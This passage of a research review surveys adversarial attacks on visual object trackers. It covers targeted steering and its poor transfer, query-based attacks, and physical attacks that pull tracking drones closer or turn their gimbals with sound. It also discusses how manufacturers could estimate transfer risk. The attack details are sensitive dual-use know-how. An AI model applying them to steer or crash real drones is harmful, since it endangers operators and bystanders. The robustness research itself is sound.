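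The AMGA study comes closest to this design. It tests one attack on seven trackers, with a noise control for each, but sets no clear limit on the noise. Its newest tracker, SeqTrack, dates from 2023. *Distractors are the Real Enemy* covers more recent trackers, but all of them are based on SAM 2, so it can't compare tracker families. Neither study includes SUTrack or SAM 3.

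## Whether attacks that steer the tracker transfer

A targeted attack must make the tracker leave its object and follow a path the attacker chose, such as a line just beside a real cyclist. Nakka and Salzmann point out that such a false path is hard to notice because it looks realistic. But even papers that present steering attacks often test transfer only by measuring how far the tracker strays from the true path.

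### Two measures of success

*SPARK* defines targeted success as the share of frames in which the centre of the predicted box lies within 20 pixels of the attacker's chosen point. *A Simple and Strong Baseline for Universal Targeted Attacks* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2021) uses the average IoU between the predicted box and the attacker's box. *SPARK*'s measure doesn't depend on the box's size, so a box with the right centre but half the intended width and height counts as a success, even though its IoU is only 0.25.

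Both measures differ from a drop in ordinary tracking scores. Suppose a cyclist crosses the picture in a 200-frame clip, and the attacker wants the box to drift to the top left. The transferred noise instead makes the victim tracker lock onto a parked car at the bottom right from frame 21 onwards. If the IoU with the cyclist was 0.8 until then, the average overlap with the true path falls from 0.8 to 0.08. The overlap with the attacker's path is close to zero, because the box never went to the top left.

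Li and colleagues made SiamFC++, a Siamese tracker, less accurate by altering only the template, but they barely steered it. Its overlap with the true path fell from 0.760 to 0.510. Its overlap with the attacker's path was 0.156, about what they measured when they used untrained noise patterns (0.144 to 0.153).

The gap also appears in white-box attacks. Nakka and Salzmann's untargeted noise, limited to 16 per pixel value, lowered SiamRPN++'s precision on OTB100 from 91% to 8%. With the same limit, their targeted noise kept the tracker within 20 pixels of the attacker's path in 54% of frames when that path was a straight line, and in 46% when it ran parallel to the object's own path.

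Success rates also depend heavily on the distance allowed. Chen, Fu and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Multi-Scenario Attacking Network for Visual Object Tracking*, trained a perturbation generator called UEN. Against the AlexNet version of SiamRPN on OTB100, UEN's targeted success rate was 35.6% when the allowed distance was 10 pixels and 86.9% when it was 15.

### Why steering should transfer badly

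Far more box positions count as a success for an untargeted attack than for a targeted one. In a search region of 255 by 255 pixels, the tracker can centre its box on about 65,000 pixels. If the object is in the middle, about 98% of these are more than 20 pixels away from it, while only about 2% are within 20 pixels of any one point the attacker might choose. Noise that pushes the box in a more or less random direction will therefore often make the tracker lose the object, but will rarely move the box close to the attacker's chosen point.

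Small errors also add up over a video. Suppose the object stands still and the noise moves the surrogate's box 3 pixels to the right per frame, as the attacker intended, but moves the victim's box only 2.5 pixels. After 40 frames the victim's box is 20 pixels behind where the attacker wanted it, and every later frame counts as a miss. On a 590-frame clip the targeted success is about 7%, even though the box is at least 20 pixels from the object in 99% of the frames.

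In practice the victim would probably not keep moving at a steady 2.5 pixels, because the two search regions drift apart and the noise becomes more misaligned with every frame.

Some trackers also stop moving their box when an attack lowers their confidence. The UEN paper tested no targeted attack on DiMP, because DiMP keeps its old box when its confidence falls below a threshold. Noise that only lowers the object's score could therefore freeze the box, which makes tracking fail once the object moves away but doesn't steer the box. To steer DiMP, an attacker has to keep its confidence high at the wrong location.

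### Targeted transfer between image classifiers

Researchers first noticed that targeted attacks transfer poorly when studying image classifiers, where a targeted attack must produce one particular wrong label. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) tested five ImageNet classifiers on 100 images. Untargeted perturbations built on one classifier typically changed each pixel value by about 23 and fooled another classifier in 61% to 95% of cases. Targeted perturbations built on a single classifier almost never produced the chosen label on another.

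The gradients of the different classifiers were nearly orthogonal. A small shared component can be enough to move an input out of its correct class, but a targeted attack must also move it into a particular class. Liu and colleagues got a large proportion of targeted perturbations to transfer by attacking several classifiers at once.

Later methods succeed much more often, even with a single surrogate. Wang and colleagues compared these methods using the same surrogate and noise limit as in their untargeted tests, but with 300 gradient steps instead of ten. The table gives the percentage of images that received the attacker's chosen label.

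| Attack | ResNet-50 (surrogate) | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 | ViT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SU | 100.0 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.9 | 4.3 |
| CFM | 99.1 | 54.2 | 46.9 | 21.6 | 46.0 |
| Everywhere | 99.8 | 64.2 | 44.5 | 23.0 | 54.7 |
| L2T | 100.0 | 80.5 | 79.4 | 41.5 | 84.3 |

SU optimises the noise on the whole image and a random crop of it, and CFM mixes features of clean images into the surrogate's layers during the attack. The Everywhere attack spreads evidence for the chosen label over many parts of the image. L2T transforms the image before computing the gradient. Wang and colleagues list L2T among the methods designed for untargeted attacks, yet it is the best of the four on every victim. However, it reached at most 3% on four of the five defended models they tested.

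Poor targeted transfer is therefore not inevitable, but it is unclear how much of this progress would carry over to trackers. A classifier's label describes the whole image, so an attacker can add evidence for it anywhere, whereas steering a tracker requires creating evidence for the tracked object in one place and weakening it in another. AMGA's untargeted attack uses ordinary classifiers as surrogates, but they can't be used directly for steering because they don't output a box for the attacker to move.

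### Steering between versions of SiamRPN

*SPARK* measures how well untargeted and targeted attacks transfer between three SiamRPN-type trackers with different backbones on OTB100. Each table cell lists the results on the AlexNet, MobileNet and ResNet versions, in that order. The precision drop is for untargeted noise, and the targeted success is for noise made to steer the tracker.

| Perturbation built on | Precision drop, in points | Targeted success, in % |
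|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.9 / 6.7 / 2.0 | 74.6 / 6.2 / 6.7 |
| MobileNet | 3.5 / 54.1 / 2.7 | 6.3 / 51.4 / 6.6 |
| ResNet | 7.5 / 16.1 / 29.8 | 6.2 / 6.5 / 23.8 |

Steering works on the tracker it was built for and fails on the other two. Under transfer, the untargeted attacks lower precision by 2.0 to 16.1 points, while the targeted results all lie between 6.2% and 6.7%. Noise from the ResNet version lowers the MobileNet version's precision by 16.1 points, compared with 6.7 for noise from the AlexNet version, but steers it no better.

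Even 6.5% is probably close to what a tracker would score with no effective attack. The attacker's path is a random walk with steps of 1 to 10 pixels. If it starts on an object that stands still, it stays within 20 pixels of the object for roughly 4% to 8% of a 590-frame clip, depending on whether the step length applies to each axis or to the whole step. A tracker that follows its object counts as steered during those frames.

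This reading is supported by a very weak attack in the same paper, which computed a single gradient step on about a tenth of the frames, reused the noise in between, and scored 6.6%. Scoring the victim's boxes against a mirror image of the attacker's path would show whether the attack steered the tracker. If that score were just as high as the score for the original path, the attack would not have steered it.

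*SPARK* suggests that too few iterations may explain the poor transfer. This is plausible, since Wang and colleagues use 30 times as many steps for targeted attacks as for untargeted ones. *SPARK* takes ten steps on every 30th frame and two on each frame in between, or 68 per 30-frame cycle. But the success rates don't look like those of an attack that nearly works, which should transfer at least somewhat between the more similar trackers.

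Steering transfers much better when the trackers share their weights. Noise built on the AlexNet and MobileNet versions also steered variants of the same trackers that update while running. It succeeded in 65.9% and 44.4% of frames, respectively, which is 86% to 88% of its success rate on the original trackers. Untargeted attacks showed the same pattern in the SAM 2 family.

The default *SPARK* attack also reads the victim's last box to add its noise to the right search region. In one test on the AlexNet version, the attacker let the surrogate track on its own and added the noise to the surrogate's search region. The untargeted precision drop shrank by 14%, from 78.9 to 67.7 points, but targeted success fell by 38%, from 74.6% to 46.2%. The surrogate was apparently the same network as the victim, so the loss came only from not having the victim's box. This fits the idea that small misses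 accumulate unless the attacker can see and correct them.

The attack similarly weakens when it isn't told which object to follow. When an object detector instead picked the object nearest the centre of the first frame, untargeted damage fell by 10% and targeted success by 32%.

Attacks that steer the tracker may transfer poorly between unrelated designs. The supplement to *SPARK* reports that noise from the AlexNet version lowered the precision of five correlation-filter trackers by only 0.2 to 3.3 points. Once the attacker's path has separated from the object's, a tracker must leave the object to follow the attacker's path, so noise that lowers precision this little can't steer it far.

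### A fake target beside the real one

Li and colleagues steer the tracker differently, by adding a faint pattern to the template and a small translucent patch, the fake target, to every search region. The same pattern and patch work on any video. During training on the GoogLeNet version of SiamFC++, they place the patch at random positions near the object and adjust the pattern and patch until the tracker puts its box on the patch. The loss covers the tracker's predictions of which positions contain the object, where the edges of the box are, and how good the box is.

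The attacker can later steer the tracker just by moving the patch. In the main tests, the fake box ran alongside the real one with a gap of 2 pixels. On the GOT-10k validation videos, the attack reduced the tracker's overlap with the true path from 0.760 to 0.153. Its overlap with the attacker's path was 0.840, so it followed the fake target more accurately than it had followed the real objects on clean video.

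Both parts of the attack are necessary. The overlap with the attacker's path was 0.160 with only the patch and 0.156 with only the template pattern. A patch alone gives the tracker an alternative target, but the real object still matches the clean template better.

Li and colleagues then applied the same pattern and patch to the AlexNet version of SiamFC++.

| Victim | True path, clean | True path, attacked | Attacker's path |
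|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet version (surrogate) | 0.760 | 0.153 | 0.840 |
| AlexNet version | 0.720 | 0.496 | 0.327 |

An overlap of 0.327 is at most a modest success, because the untrained patterns already scored about 0.15 on the surrogate. They may have scored this high partly because the true path and the attacker's path sometimes coincide, for example when the object leaves no room for a box beside it. In the direct attack, 12.3% of frames counted as successful for the true path and 89.0% for the attacker's. These shares add up to more than 100%, which is impossible at the usual threshold of 0.5 if the two boxes never overlap.

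If the same baseline applies to the AlexNet version, the attack added about 0.18 there, compared with 0.69 on the surrogate, so about a quarter of the steering transferred. The loss of overlap with the true path transferred somewhat better, at 37% of the loss on the surrogate.

This is still the best evidence that steering can transfer between trackers with different backbones. The two trackers share a design, however, and the attack is easy to see. Within the patch, SSIM is only 0.56 for the altered search region and 0.79 for the altered template.

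A fake target may also transfer better than noise because the tracker can recover from small errors in following it. If the victim's box falls a few pixels behind, the patch is still at the right place in the picture, and the tracker can catch up in the next frame. Noise spread over the whole search region gives the tracker no such position to return to. Testing both kinds of perturbation on the same pair of trackers would show whether this is the reason.

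### Transfer results without the attacker's path

Li and colleagues also tested three other Siamese trackers on OTB2015. The overlap with the true path fell from 0.672 to 0.237 for Ocean, from 0.676 to 0.418 for SiamRPN++ and from 0.666 to 0.483 for SiamRPN. In their text, they say the overlap for Ocean fell from 0.902 to 0.282, but their table lists those two figures as precision.

The paper doesn't report the overlap with the attacker's path for any of these three trackers. Ocean may have followed the fake target most of the time, since the fake target sits right beside the object and a tracker that leaves the object could easily land on it. But Ocean's score may also have dropped because of the template pattern, which alone can make a tracker fail without steering it, as it did on SiamFC++.

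*Enhancing Tracking Robustness with Auxiliary Adversarial Defense Networks* nevertheless describes the perturbation as transferring directly to other trackers "to achieve targeted attacks". The published figures only partly support this, and only for another version of SiamFC++.

Other work also lacks tests of whether steering transfers. Nakka and Salzmann measured steering only on SiamRPN++, the tracker they trained on. Their transfer tests used untargeted noise, which hardly affected SiamFC. UEN's untargeted noise cut the success score by 24.5% to 62.0% when transferred between three SiamRPN-type trackers, far more than *SPARK* achieved, but its designers did not test whether targeted noise transfers. UEN would be a good candidate for that test because its untargeted noise transfers well enough that steering might too.

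Newer work hasn't filled the gap. *When Efficiency Becomes Fragility* (2026), a study of attacks on drone trackers, still describes the traditional objective as pushing the predicted box as far as possible from the true one. *FlyTrap* (2025) reports targeted transfer for a physical attack on tracking drones, but the average success rate was 13.1% without the design that makes the attack's pull steady and only 4.0% with it.

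### Steering with only the tracker's box

An attacker who can query the victim tracker doesn't depend on transfer. But the IoU attack can't simply be reversed to steer the tracker. Jia and colleagues lower the overlap with the clean box, so even a small shift gives them feedback.

A targeted search would instead try to raise the IoU with a chosen box. Suppose all boxes are 40 pixels wide and at the same height, with the clean box starting at x = 100 and the chosen one at x = 180. A candidate that moves the tracker's box to x = 105 is better than one that moves it to x = 95, but both have an IoU of zero with the chosen box. The score stays at zero until the box passes x = 140, so it can't guide the search over the first 40 pixels.

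The heavy-noise image that guides the original search doesn't help either. Strong random noise makes the tracker lose its object, but there's no reason to expect it to move the box to the chosen place.

The chosen box must also lie inside the search region, because the tracker can't place its box elsewhere. If the region is 200 pixels wide and centred on a 50-pixel object, the box can move at most 75 pixels to either side before part of it is outside. Many trackers also favour boxes near the centre of the region. Nakka and Salzmann's untargeted attack on SiamRPN++ was strongest when they placed the false object six grid positions from the centre, which left a success score of 13.8%. At ten positions the score was 22.6%, and they attribute the weaker effect to the tracker's preference for the centre.

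### Possible remedies

Jia and colleagues tested only the untargeted search, so the following ideas for box-only steering are reasoning rather than results.

The simplest change is to replace IoU with the distance between the centres of the two boxes. In the example above, the candidate at x = 105 is 75 pixels from the chosen box and the one at x = 95 is 85 pixels away, so the attacker knows which to keep. Generalised IoU, which also takes size into account, would work as well. For boxes A and B and the smallest box C that encloses both,

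GIoU = IoU − (area of C − area of A ∪ B) / area of C.

The two candidates score −0.30 and −0.36. UEN already uses this measure in its untargeted attack to find boxes far away from the object.

A better way to score the attack doesn't guarantee a smooth search, however. A Siamese tracker reports the candidate box with the highest score. If the noise raises the score at the chosen place from very low to almost the highest, the reported box may not move, and the attacker sees no progress. An attacker who could read the tracker's confidence values would see the increase, which no choice of distance measure can reveal.

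Small steps would help with both the lack of overlap and the limited search region. If the attacker moves the chosen box 10 pixels per frame, the box starts with an IoU of 0.60 with the current 40-pixel box, so even plain IoU can guide the attack. The search region moves with each successful step, and eight frames are enough to cover 80 pixels. White-box attacks already work in small steps. *SPARK* uses steps of up to 10 pixels per frame, and Nakka and Salzmann's straight paths move 3 pixels along each axis.

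Each step would probably take more queries than a step of an untargeted attack. If random noise moves the box in all directions equally often, only a quarter of the candidates move it within 45 degrees of the chosen direction, so the attacker would need about four times as many candidates to find the same number of useful ones. For SiamRPN++, that would raise the reported 21.2 queries per frame to about 85 if nearly all queries test candidates.

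The real object is another obstacle. For the first few steps it is still in the search region and may draw the box back. After it leaves that region, the attacker must still give the tracker something to follow, because otherwise DiMP may freeze and a long-term tracker such as LTMU may start searching for the object again.

Another option is to start with an image that already succeeds, as the Boundary Attack does. The attacker could copy the object from the first frame, paste it at the chosen place and blur out the real one. If the tracker then puts its box on the pasted copy, the attacker can move the image step by step towards the clean frame, keeping only changes that leave the box there. This avoids the problem of zero overlap. But the Boundary Attack needs far too many queries to converge on every frame of a video, and stopping early would leave visible traces of the pasted object.

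Combining transfer with queries may reduce the number of queries an attack needs. Nakka and Salzmann prepare 12 perturbations that each push the surrogate's box in a different direction, and pick the most suitable one for each frame. On an unknown victim, an attacker could first try each of the 12 once and note where the box moves. A pattern meant to push the box right is still useful for steering if it consistently pushes the box up. These queries would not help against a tracker such as SiamFC, though, if the targeted patterns barely move its box, as was the case with the untargeted one.

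## What access a real attacker would have

Most query and transfer attacks on trackers assume that the attacker can alter the video before the tracker receives it. The term "black-box" does not specify whether the attacker can do this, restart the tracker, or read its bounding boxes during a live flight, and each attack needs a different combination of these abilities.

### What the attacker reads and what they change

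An attacker who has the tracker's weights can compute gradients. With a copy of the tracker that can be reset, an attacker can test many versions of the same frame, as the IoU attack requires. A live system outputs one box per frame, so the attacker gets one test per frame and can't undo it. Someone standing below a drone doesn't see the boxes, only how the drone and its camera move. An attacker may also work without observing the tracker's output and rely entirely on transfer from another tracker.

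To change every frame, the attacker must control the video stream throughout the attack. Changing only the first frame requires control only at the moment the operator marks the object, but a live attacker rarely gets to choose that moment.

An attacker can change the scene without access to the video. STA does this with a painted car, and AttrackZone does it with a projector, although *ControlLoc* (2024) describes AttrackZone as an attack on Siamese trackers by someone who has their weights. *Banshee* (Li, Brewington and colleagues, 2026) uses sound to turn a drone's camera, without changing the video or the scene's appearance. *Fast Object Removal Attacks on Safety-Critical Video-based Perception Systems* (Hasan, Salek and colleagues, 2026) instead edits the video itself to remove people and vehicles.

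| What the attacker reads from the victim | Changes pixels throughout the video | Changes the first frame only | Changes the scene or the camera's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its weights | SPARK, RTAA, ABBG, CSA, fake target | One-Shot Attack | STA, AttrackZone, FlyTrap on open trackers |
| Boxes from a copy they can reset | IoU attack, low-frequency attack | DIMBA | – |
| Boxes from the live system | SPARK and CSA, transferred | – | – |
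| Only the movement of its camera or drone | – | – | Banshee |
| Nothing | AMGA, DistractAttack on the whole video, object removal | DistractAttack on the first frame | STA, transferred; FlyTrap on commercial drones |

SPARK and CSA need the victim tracker's live box outputs even in transfer attacks, because they add noise to the victim's search region. DistractAttack avoids this by altering the whole frame. AMGA belongs one column further right if it alters only the first frame.

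### Why not just replace the video?

An attacker who can rewrite every frame in real time has simpler options than searching for adversarial noise. They could blank the picture, replay old footage or remove the object. Any of these could stop a camera from following a person, and none requires querying the tracker.

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, raised the general form of this objection about defences for image classifiers. An attacker who wants driverless cars to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. They looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need the altered image to look identical to the original, and found no compelling case.

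Later experiments strengthen the objection. In *STOP! Camera Spoofing via the in-Vehicle IP Network*, Peri and Wool (2024) built a tool that lets an attacker who has taken over another computer on a car's internal network insert whole fake frames, or just a picture of a stop sign, into the camera's stream. They assume the attacker can reuse the previous frame but has no time to capture the current one, alter it and send it on. This limit hurts noise attacks more than replacement, because the IoU attack fits its noise to the current frame, while a picture of a stop sign can be prepared in advance.

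Hasan and colleagues erased objects from the video of a fixed camera at a road intersection. Their software finds each object with an ordinary detector, looks for the most recent frame in which that spot was empty, and pastes in the background from that frame. The attack succeeded in 94.48% of frames and took 0.074 to 0.172 seconds per frame. The low-frequency query attack takes about as long, though on different hardware. Erasing objects requires no knowledge of the victim's model.

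Hasan and colleagues tested object detectors, but a tracker would also fail if its search region were empty. But the method needs a nearly still camera, because the old background must line up with the new frame, so it would not work in this form on a drone that follows a moving person.

### Staying unnoticed

An attacker who controls the video stream might add faint noise rather than blank the screen or remove a person, because an operator would notice those changes but might not notice the noise. *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (2018) describes such an attacker, who wants the system to misclassify certain actions while recognising all others correctly, so that nothing seems wrong.

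This reply works better for a classifier than for a tracker with a human operator. If the operator's screen shows the box, they can see it leave the cyclist and settle on a parked car. The noise hides only the cause of the failure. That may still help the attacker, since trackers also lose objects without any attack, and the operator may blame the software. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtle changes can give an attacker deniability and more time before someone detects them, but they argue that an attacker who can't manage a subtle change may still succeed with an obvious one.

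Object removal weakens the reply further. The altered frames had an SSIM above 0.996, and several pretrained tamper detectors had trouble telling them from real ones. That score overstates how well the edits are hidden, because most of each frame is unchanged, but the noise attacks leave traces across much more of the picture. An operator already watching the person would see them vanish, but one who looked at the screen a minute later would see an ordinary empty street.

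An attacker therefore has the most reason to use noise when the camera is moving, the tracker's boxes go straight to a flight controller, and a person only watches the video without the boxes or reviews it later. Even then, malware on the computer that runs the tracker might be able to change the boxes directly and leave the video untouched.

### Attacks as measurements

The other reply is that these attacks are useful to a tracker's developer even if no criminal ever controls the video stream. A query attack can show that the tracker fails on frames very close to ordinary ones.

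This is a good reason to run such attacks, but not to choose query attacks in particular. A developer has the weights and can use gradient attacks, which find far worse failures, as ABBG did on MixFormer. Query attacks make more sense for a buyer or regulator who has a working copy of the tracker but not its weights.

Black-box attacks can also expose a faulty robustness test. Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for when a tracker appears more robust to an attacker who has its weights than to one who sees only its output boxes, and they treat it as a sign that the evaluation is incomplete. The low-frequency attack's lead over the gradient attacks may be an example.

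### Preparing on a copy

Many attackers would have partial access. They can download an open tracker, or buy the same model of drone, and prepare the attack at home.

If the target runs an open tracker and the attacker has the same weights, the attacker has white-box access and little reason to use a query attack. An attacker who buys a product with a built-in tracker has less access. They can restart it as often as they like and may see its bounding boxes on the controller's screen, but they may have no way to feed it altered frames. They can still hold objects in front of the camera and see how the tracker responds.

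*GhostImage* (2020), a study of attacks on camera-based classifiers, distinguishes two kinds of attacker. A "camera-aware" attacker owns the same type of camera and learns how that camera responds by treating it as a black box. A "system-aware" attacker also knows the classifier's architecture and parameters.

Preparing an attack in advance helps only if the result works on video the attacker hasn't seen. The IoU attack fits its noise to one frame and then its neighbours, and DIMBA fits its noise to the first frame of a recorded clip, so neither is much use against a later flight. A painted or printed pattern is easier to prepare because the attacker can test the same object in many places before using it. The attacker's copy of the tracker must also match the victim tracker. If the manufacturer has since changed the tracking model in a software update, the old copy is only a surrogate for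 the new model.

### An umbrella that draws a drone closer

*FlyTrap* (2025) is the best-documented physical attack of this kind. A person being followed by a drone, at a distance of up to about 20 metres, opens an umbrella with a printed pattern and points it at the drone. The drone then flies closer, which could bring it within reach of a net or make it crash.

The attack uses the way such drones judge distance. They typically try to keep the box at its original size, so a smaller box means that the person has moved away and the drone should catch up. The pattern makes the tracker put its box on a small part of the umbrella. If the box is r times as long as the umbrella and the umbrella is λ times as long as the person, a drone that started at distance d₀ settles at

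d = λ · r · d₀.

With λ = 0.6, r = 0.5 and a start at 12 metres, the drone stops at 3.6 metres.

*FlyTrap*'s main threat model assumes that the attacker knows the tracking model completely, on the grounds that they can buy the same drone and reverse-engineer it. The attacker also has videos of people being followed, but not necessarily of the same person or place as in the attack. The tests used MixFormer and three versions of SiamRPN, with AlexNet, ResNet and MobileNet backbones.

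A frame counts as a success if the tracker's box lies inside the umbrella, is small enough and has high enough confidence. The paper averages the success rate over many thresholds for size and confidence. The table gives this average in percent, with each pattern tested on the tracker it was made for. The photo shows a tracked person and is printed on the umbrella at the size that worked best.

| Victim tracker | Photo of a person | Basic pattern | Pattern for steady pulling |
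|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3 | 42.0 | 78.7 |
| SiamRPN, AlexNet | 37.2 | 17.0 | 35.6 |
| SiamRPN, ResNet | 24.9 | 44.3 | 50.8 |
| SiamRPN, MobileNet | 35.5 | 32.1 | 49.1 |
| Average | 36.0 | 33.9 | 53.6 |

The steady-pulling pattern comes from simulating the umbrella at ever shorter distances, so that the box keeps shrinking as the drone approaches. It beats the photo on three of the four trackers. The photo needs no model, but it generalises poorly. For people and places the attacker hadn't prepared for, it averaged 12.6%, compared with 34.0% for the steady-pulling pattern.

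In physical tests, someone carried the drone towards the umbrella until the box was back at its original size. Both steady-pulling umbrellas, made for MixFormer and the ResNet version, brought the drone within half a metre every time. The basic umbrellas never brought it that close. They brought it within 9 metres every time, but the starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres, so some tests began within 9 metres.

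### Steady pulling or transfer

The pattern that pulls most effectively transferred least well to other trackers, averaging 4.0% compared with 13.1% for the basic pattern. The basic pattern made on MixFormer transferred best, at 18.2%.

This may be because it looks roughly like a standing person, which any tracker following a person might accept as a match. The steady-pulling pattern has a nested structure that seems to suit one particular network. But the human shape also limits the pull, because the tracker locks onto one fixed part of the umbrella and the box stops shrinking relative to it.

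This is a form of steering, which rarely transfers between trackers. FlyTrap's task is easier than most because the chosen box lies inside an object that already covers the person, so the tracker doesn't have to leave its search region or follow a long path.

Even so, 18.2% is weak compared with the photo's average of 36.0%. An attacker who knew nothing about the tracker, but knew whom it would follow and where, might do better with the photo.

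### Tests on commercial drones

*FlyTrap* also reports tests on three drones whose tracking software was unknown, with ten flights each. Only the umbrella with the basic MixFormer pattern worked.

| Drone | Starting distance | Within 9 m | Within 6 m | Within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| DJI Neo | About 2 m | – | – | 60% |
| HoverAir X1 | About 2 m | – | – | 80% |

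These results show that a pattern made on an open tracker can affect closed products. On the DJI Mini 4 Pro, the controller's screen showed the box shrinking onto a small part of the umbrella as the drone approached, so the attack worked as intended. None of the drones reacted to a plain black umbrella in ten tests, so covering the person was probably not enough on its own.

The success rates are very uncertain, since six successes in ten flights are compatible with a true rate between about 26% and 88%. The two drones that came within half a metre had only about 1.5 metres to cover. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started much further away and never came that close.

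An umbrella printed with a photo of a person would have been a more demanding control than a black one. The successful pattern resembles a person, so a photo might have worked just as well on these drones. If it did, the result would reflect how the drones recognise people more than transfer from MixFormer.

The umbrella can go unnoticed even if it doesn't look like an ordinary one. In a survey of 200 people, 79% saw nothing abnormal about using an umbrella on a dry day, and only 10 people picked the patterned one as the most suspicious of nine. Gilmer and colleagues call this kind of limit a "non-suspicious input", meaning the attacker may use anything that looks real, however different it is from the original scene.

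### Turning the camera instead

Banshee also uses a purchased copy, but of the gimbal, the motorised mount that keeps a drone's camera steady. Sound can disturb the gimbal's motion sensor, so that the gimbal corrects for a movement that never happened and turns the camera. The attacker first measures this response on the copy, then uses sound during the attack to turn the camera so that a second person appears where the tracker expects the first.

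The attacker can't see the drone's video or the tracker's bounding boxes. They measure the positions of the drone and the two people, track the gimbal's movement, and use these to estimate the camera's view. They then run a surrogate tracker on that estimate. The surrogate doesn't process images, so for a SiamRPN-type tracker it assumes the network will recognise both people and models how the tracker chooses between them.

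The attack exploits the trackers' shared assumption that an object moves smoothly and stays near its last position, which may be why it works on trackers with different networks. In simulation, the tracker switched to the wrong object in 75.0% of trials and either switched or lost its object in 93.6%. SiamRPN and DaSiamRPN switched more often than SORT, which relies mainly on motion, because they treated the second person as a good match. However, attacks planned with a motion-based surrogate worked much less well on appearance-based trackers, and vice versa.

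Li and colleagues then attacked a closed commercial drone hovering at about 5 metres. Its tracker switched to the wrong person in 60% of trials and failed in one way or the other in 80%. They had attached a sound source and a motion sensor to the gimbal beforehand, which requires physical access. Attacks through the air also worked in bench tests, but with a speaker only about 10 centimetres from the gimbal.

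Both physical attacks come from researchers testing their own equipment. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) found that supposedly real-world attacks on machine learning commonly came from academics acting without malice, and that it was often unclear who else would want to carry them out. A motive is easier to imagine for attacks on drones that follow people, since the person being followed may want to get away.

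### What a closed product hides

Manufacturers rarely publish their tracking models, and the attacker also doesn't know what the surrounding software does. It may crop, resize, compress or stabilise the picture first, which can weaken or shift the attacker's pattern. It may run a detector that finds the person again after the tracker fails. The drone's flight controller may also ignore boxes with low confidence, or combine them with data from distance sensors and the drone's own motion.

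These parts could explain why the DJI Mini 4 Pro never crashed. *FlyTrap* suggests that the Mini checks its tracker's state more carefully than the two lighter drones do, but this is a guess based on how the drones behaved.

Peri and Wool argue, however, that a second sensor would not stop their fake stop signs, because driving software tends to respond to a confident warning from any one sensor. But a drone would be harder to fool with an umbrella if it flew closer only when its camera and a distance sensor agreed.

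An attacker can also infer hidden details of a tracker from its behaviour. Li and colleagues found that an appearance-based surrogate worked better on the commercial drone than a motion-based one. They inferred, without seeing any of the drone's bounding boxes, that it probably uses an appearance-based tracker.

### Estimating transfer risk with several surrogates

A manufacturer might want to know how likely an attack built on another model is to work on its product. *Contract And Conquer* (2026) points out that transfer attacks come with no guarantee of success, and the painted car, for example, failed against other Siamese trackers. But one failed transfer is weak evidence of safety, because an attack built on a different surrogate might have worked.

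Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose testing a model with attacks from several surrogates, some similar to it and some not. They consider complete coverage infeasible. To measure similarity, they use centred kernel alignment (CKA). The tester runs the same images through two networks and makes a table for each, K and L, of how alike its responses to every pair of images are. Then

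CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L)),

where HSIC measures how strongly two tables vary together. The result lies between 0 and 1. Cox and Bunzel suggest counting surrogates above about 0.55 as similar and those below about 0.35 as dissimilar, and using at least five in total for better statistics.

The proposal has no experiments of its own. It builds on *The Relationship Between Network Similarity and Transferability of Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which found that the success of some transferred attacks varied widely between convolutional networks. Calculating CKA also requires the target's internal responses, which a manufacturer has but an outside tester with a closed drone doesn't.

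The best evidence for using many surrogates comes from deepfake detectors, which classify images as real or manipulated. In *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones, two kinds of pretraining and five training sets. They attacked each detector with images made using each of the others, with two attack methods and a limit of 8 out of 255 on the change to any pixel value.

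| How they chose the surrogate | AutoAttack | CW-EOT | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all other detectors | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Best for each image, without close relatives | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Best for each image, from all other detectors | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

CW-EOT optimises the noise under small random rotations, shifts and changes of scale, which may help it transfer. "Without close relatives" excludes surrogates that share the target's backbone or were trained on all of the manipulated images used to train the target. With those excluded, noise from at least one surrogate still fooled the average detector on nearly two thirds of the images.

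However, an attacker doesn't know in advance which surrogate will work on which image. In the middle row, the attacker gets at least 60 attempts per image, from two attacks on each of 30 or more surrogates. If the attempts were independent, a 1.7% success rate per attempt would be enough to reach 64%. The average is therefore closer to the risk from an attacker who gets one try, while the best-case figures describe one who can first test every attempt on a copy of the target. FlyTrap's tests on commercial drones are a small example of the best case, since only one of the umbrellas worked and the experimenters could find out which.

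The results also help a tester choose surrogates. AutoAttack's success rate rose by 22 percentage points when the surrogate and target shared a backbone. CW-EOT's rose by 21 points with shared pretraining and by 19 with shared training data. This fits the strong transfer between trackers that use the same SAM 2.1 weights. A surrogate's robustness is a less useful guide. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended image classifiers by robustness and found no consistent link between a classifier's rank and how well attacks built on it transferred.

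Using a single surrogate can also overstate the risk. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that the common test with one undefended ResNet-50 can overestimate how well attacks transfer, because a high success rate may come from the choice of surrogate.

*Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* (2025) offers a theoretical reason to use more surrogate models. It derives an upper bound on how badly an adversarial image may do across a population of surrogates, and part of this bound shrinks as the attacker samples more models from that population. The bound is of little help in predicting how the image will do against a product that differs from all of them, such as a drone with a re-detection module that no surrogate has.

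These studies cover single images, so their method would need some changes to test a tracker. A manufacturer could build patterns using Siamese, discriminative and transformer trackers, run each pattern on the complete product, and report the share of clips in which at least one pattern works after one, five and twenty attempts. Testing the complete product matters because a pattern that shifts the tracker's box may not change where the drone flies.
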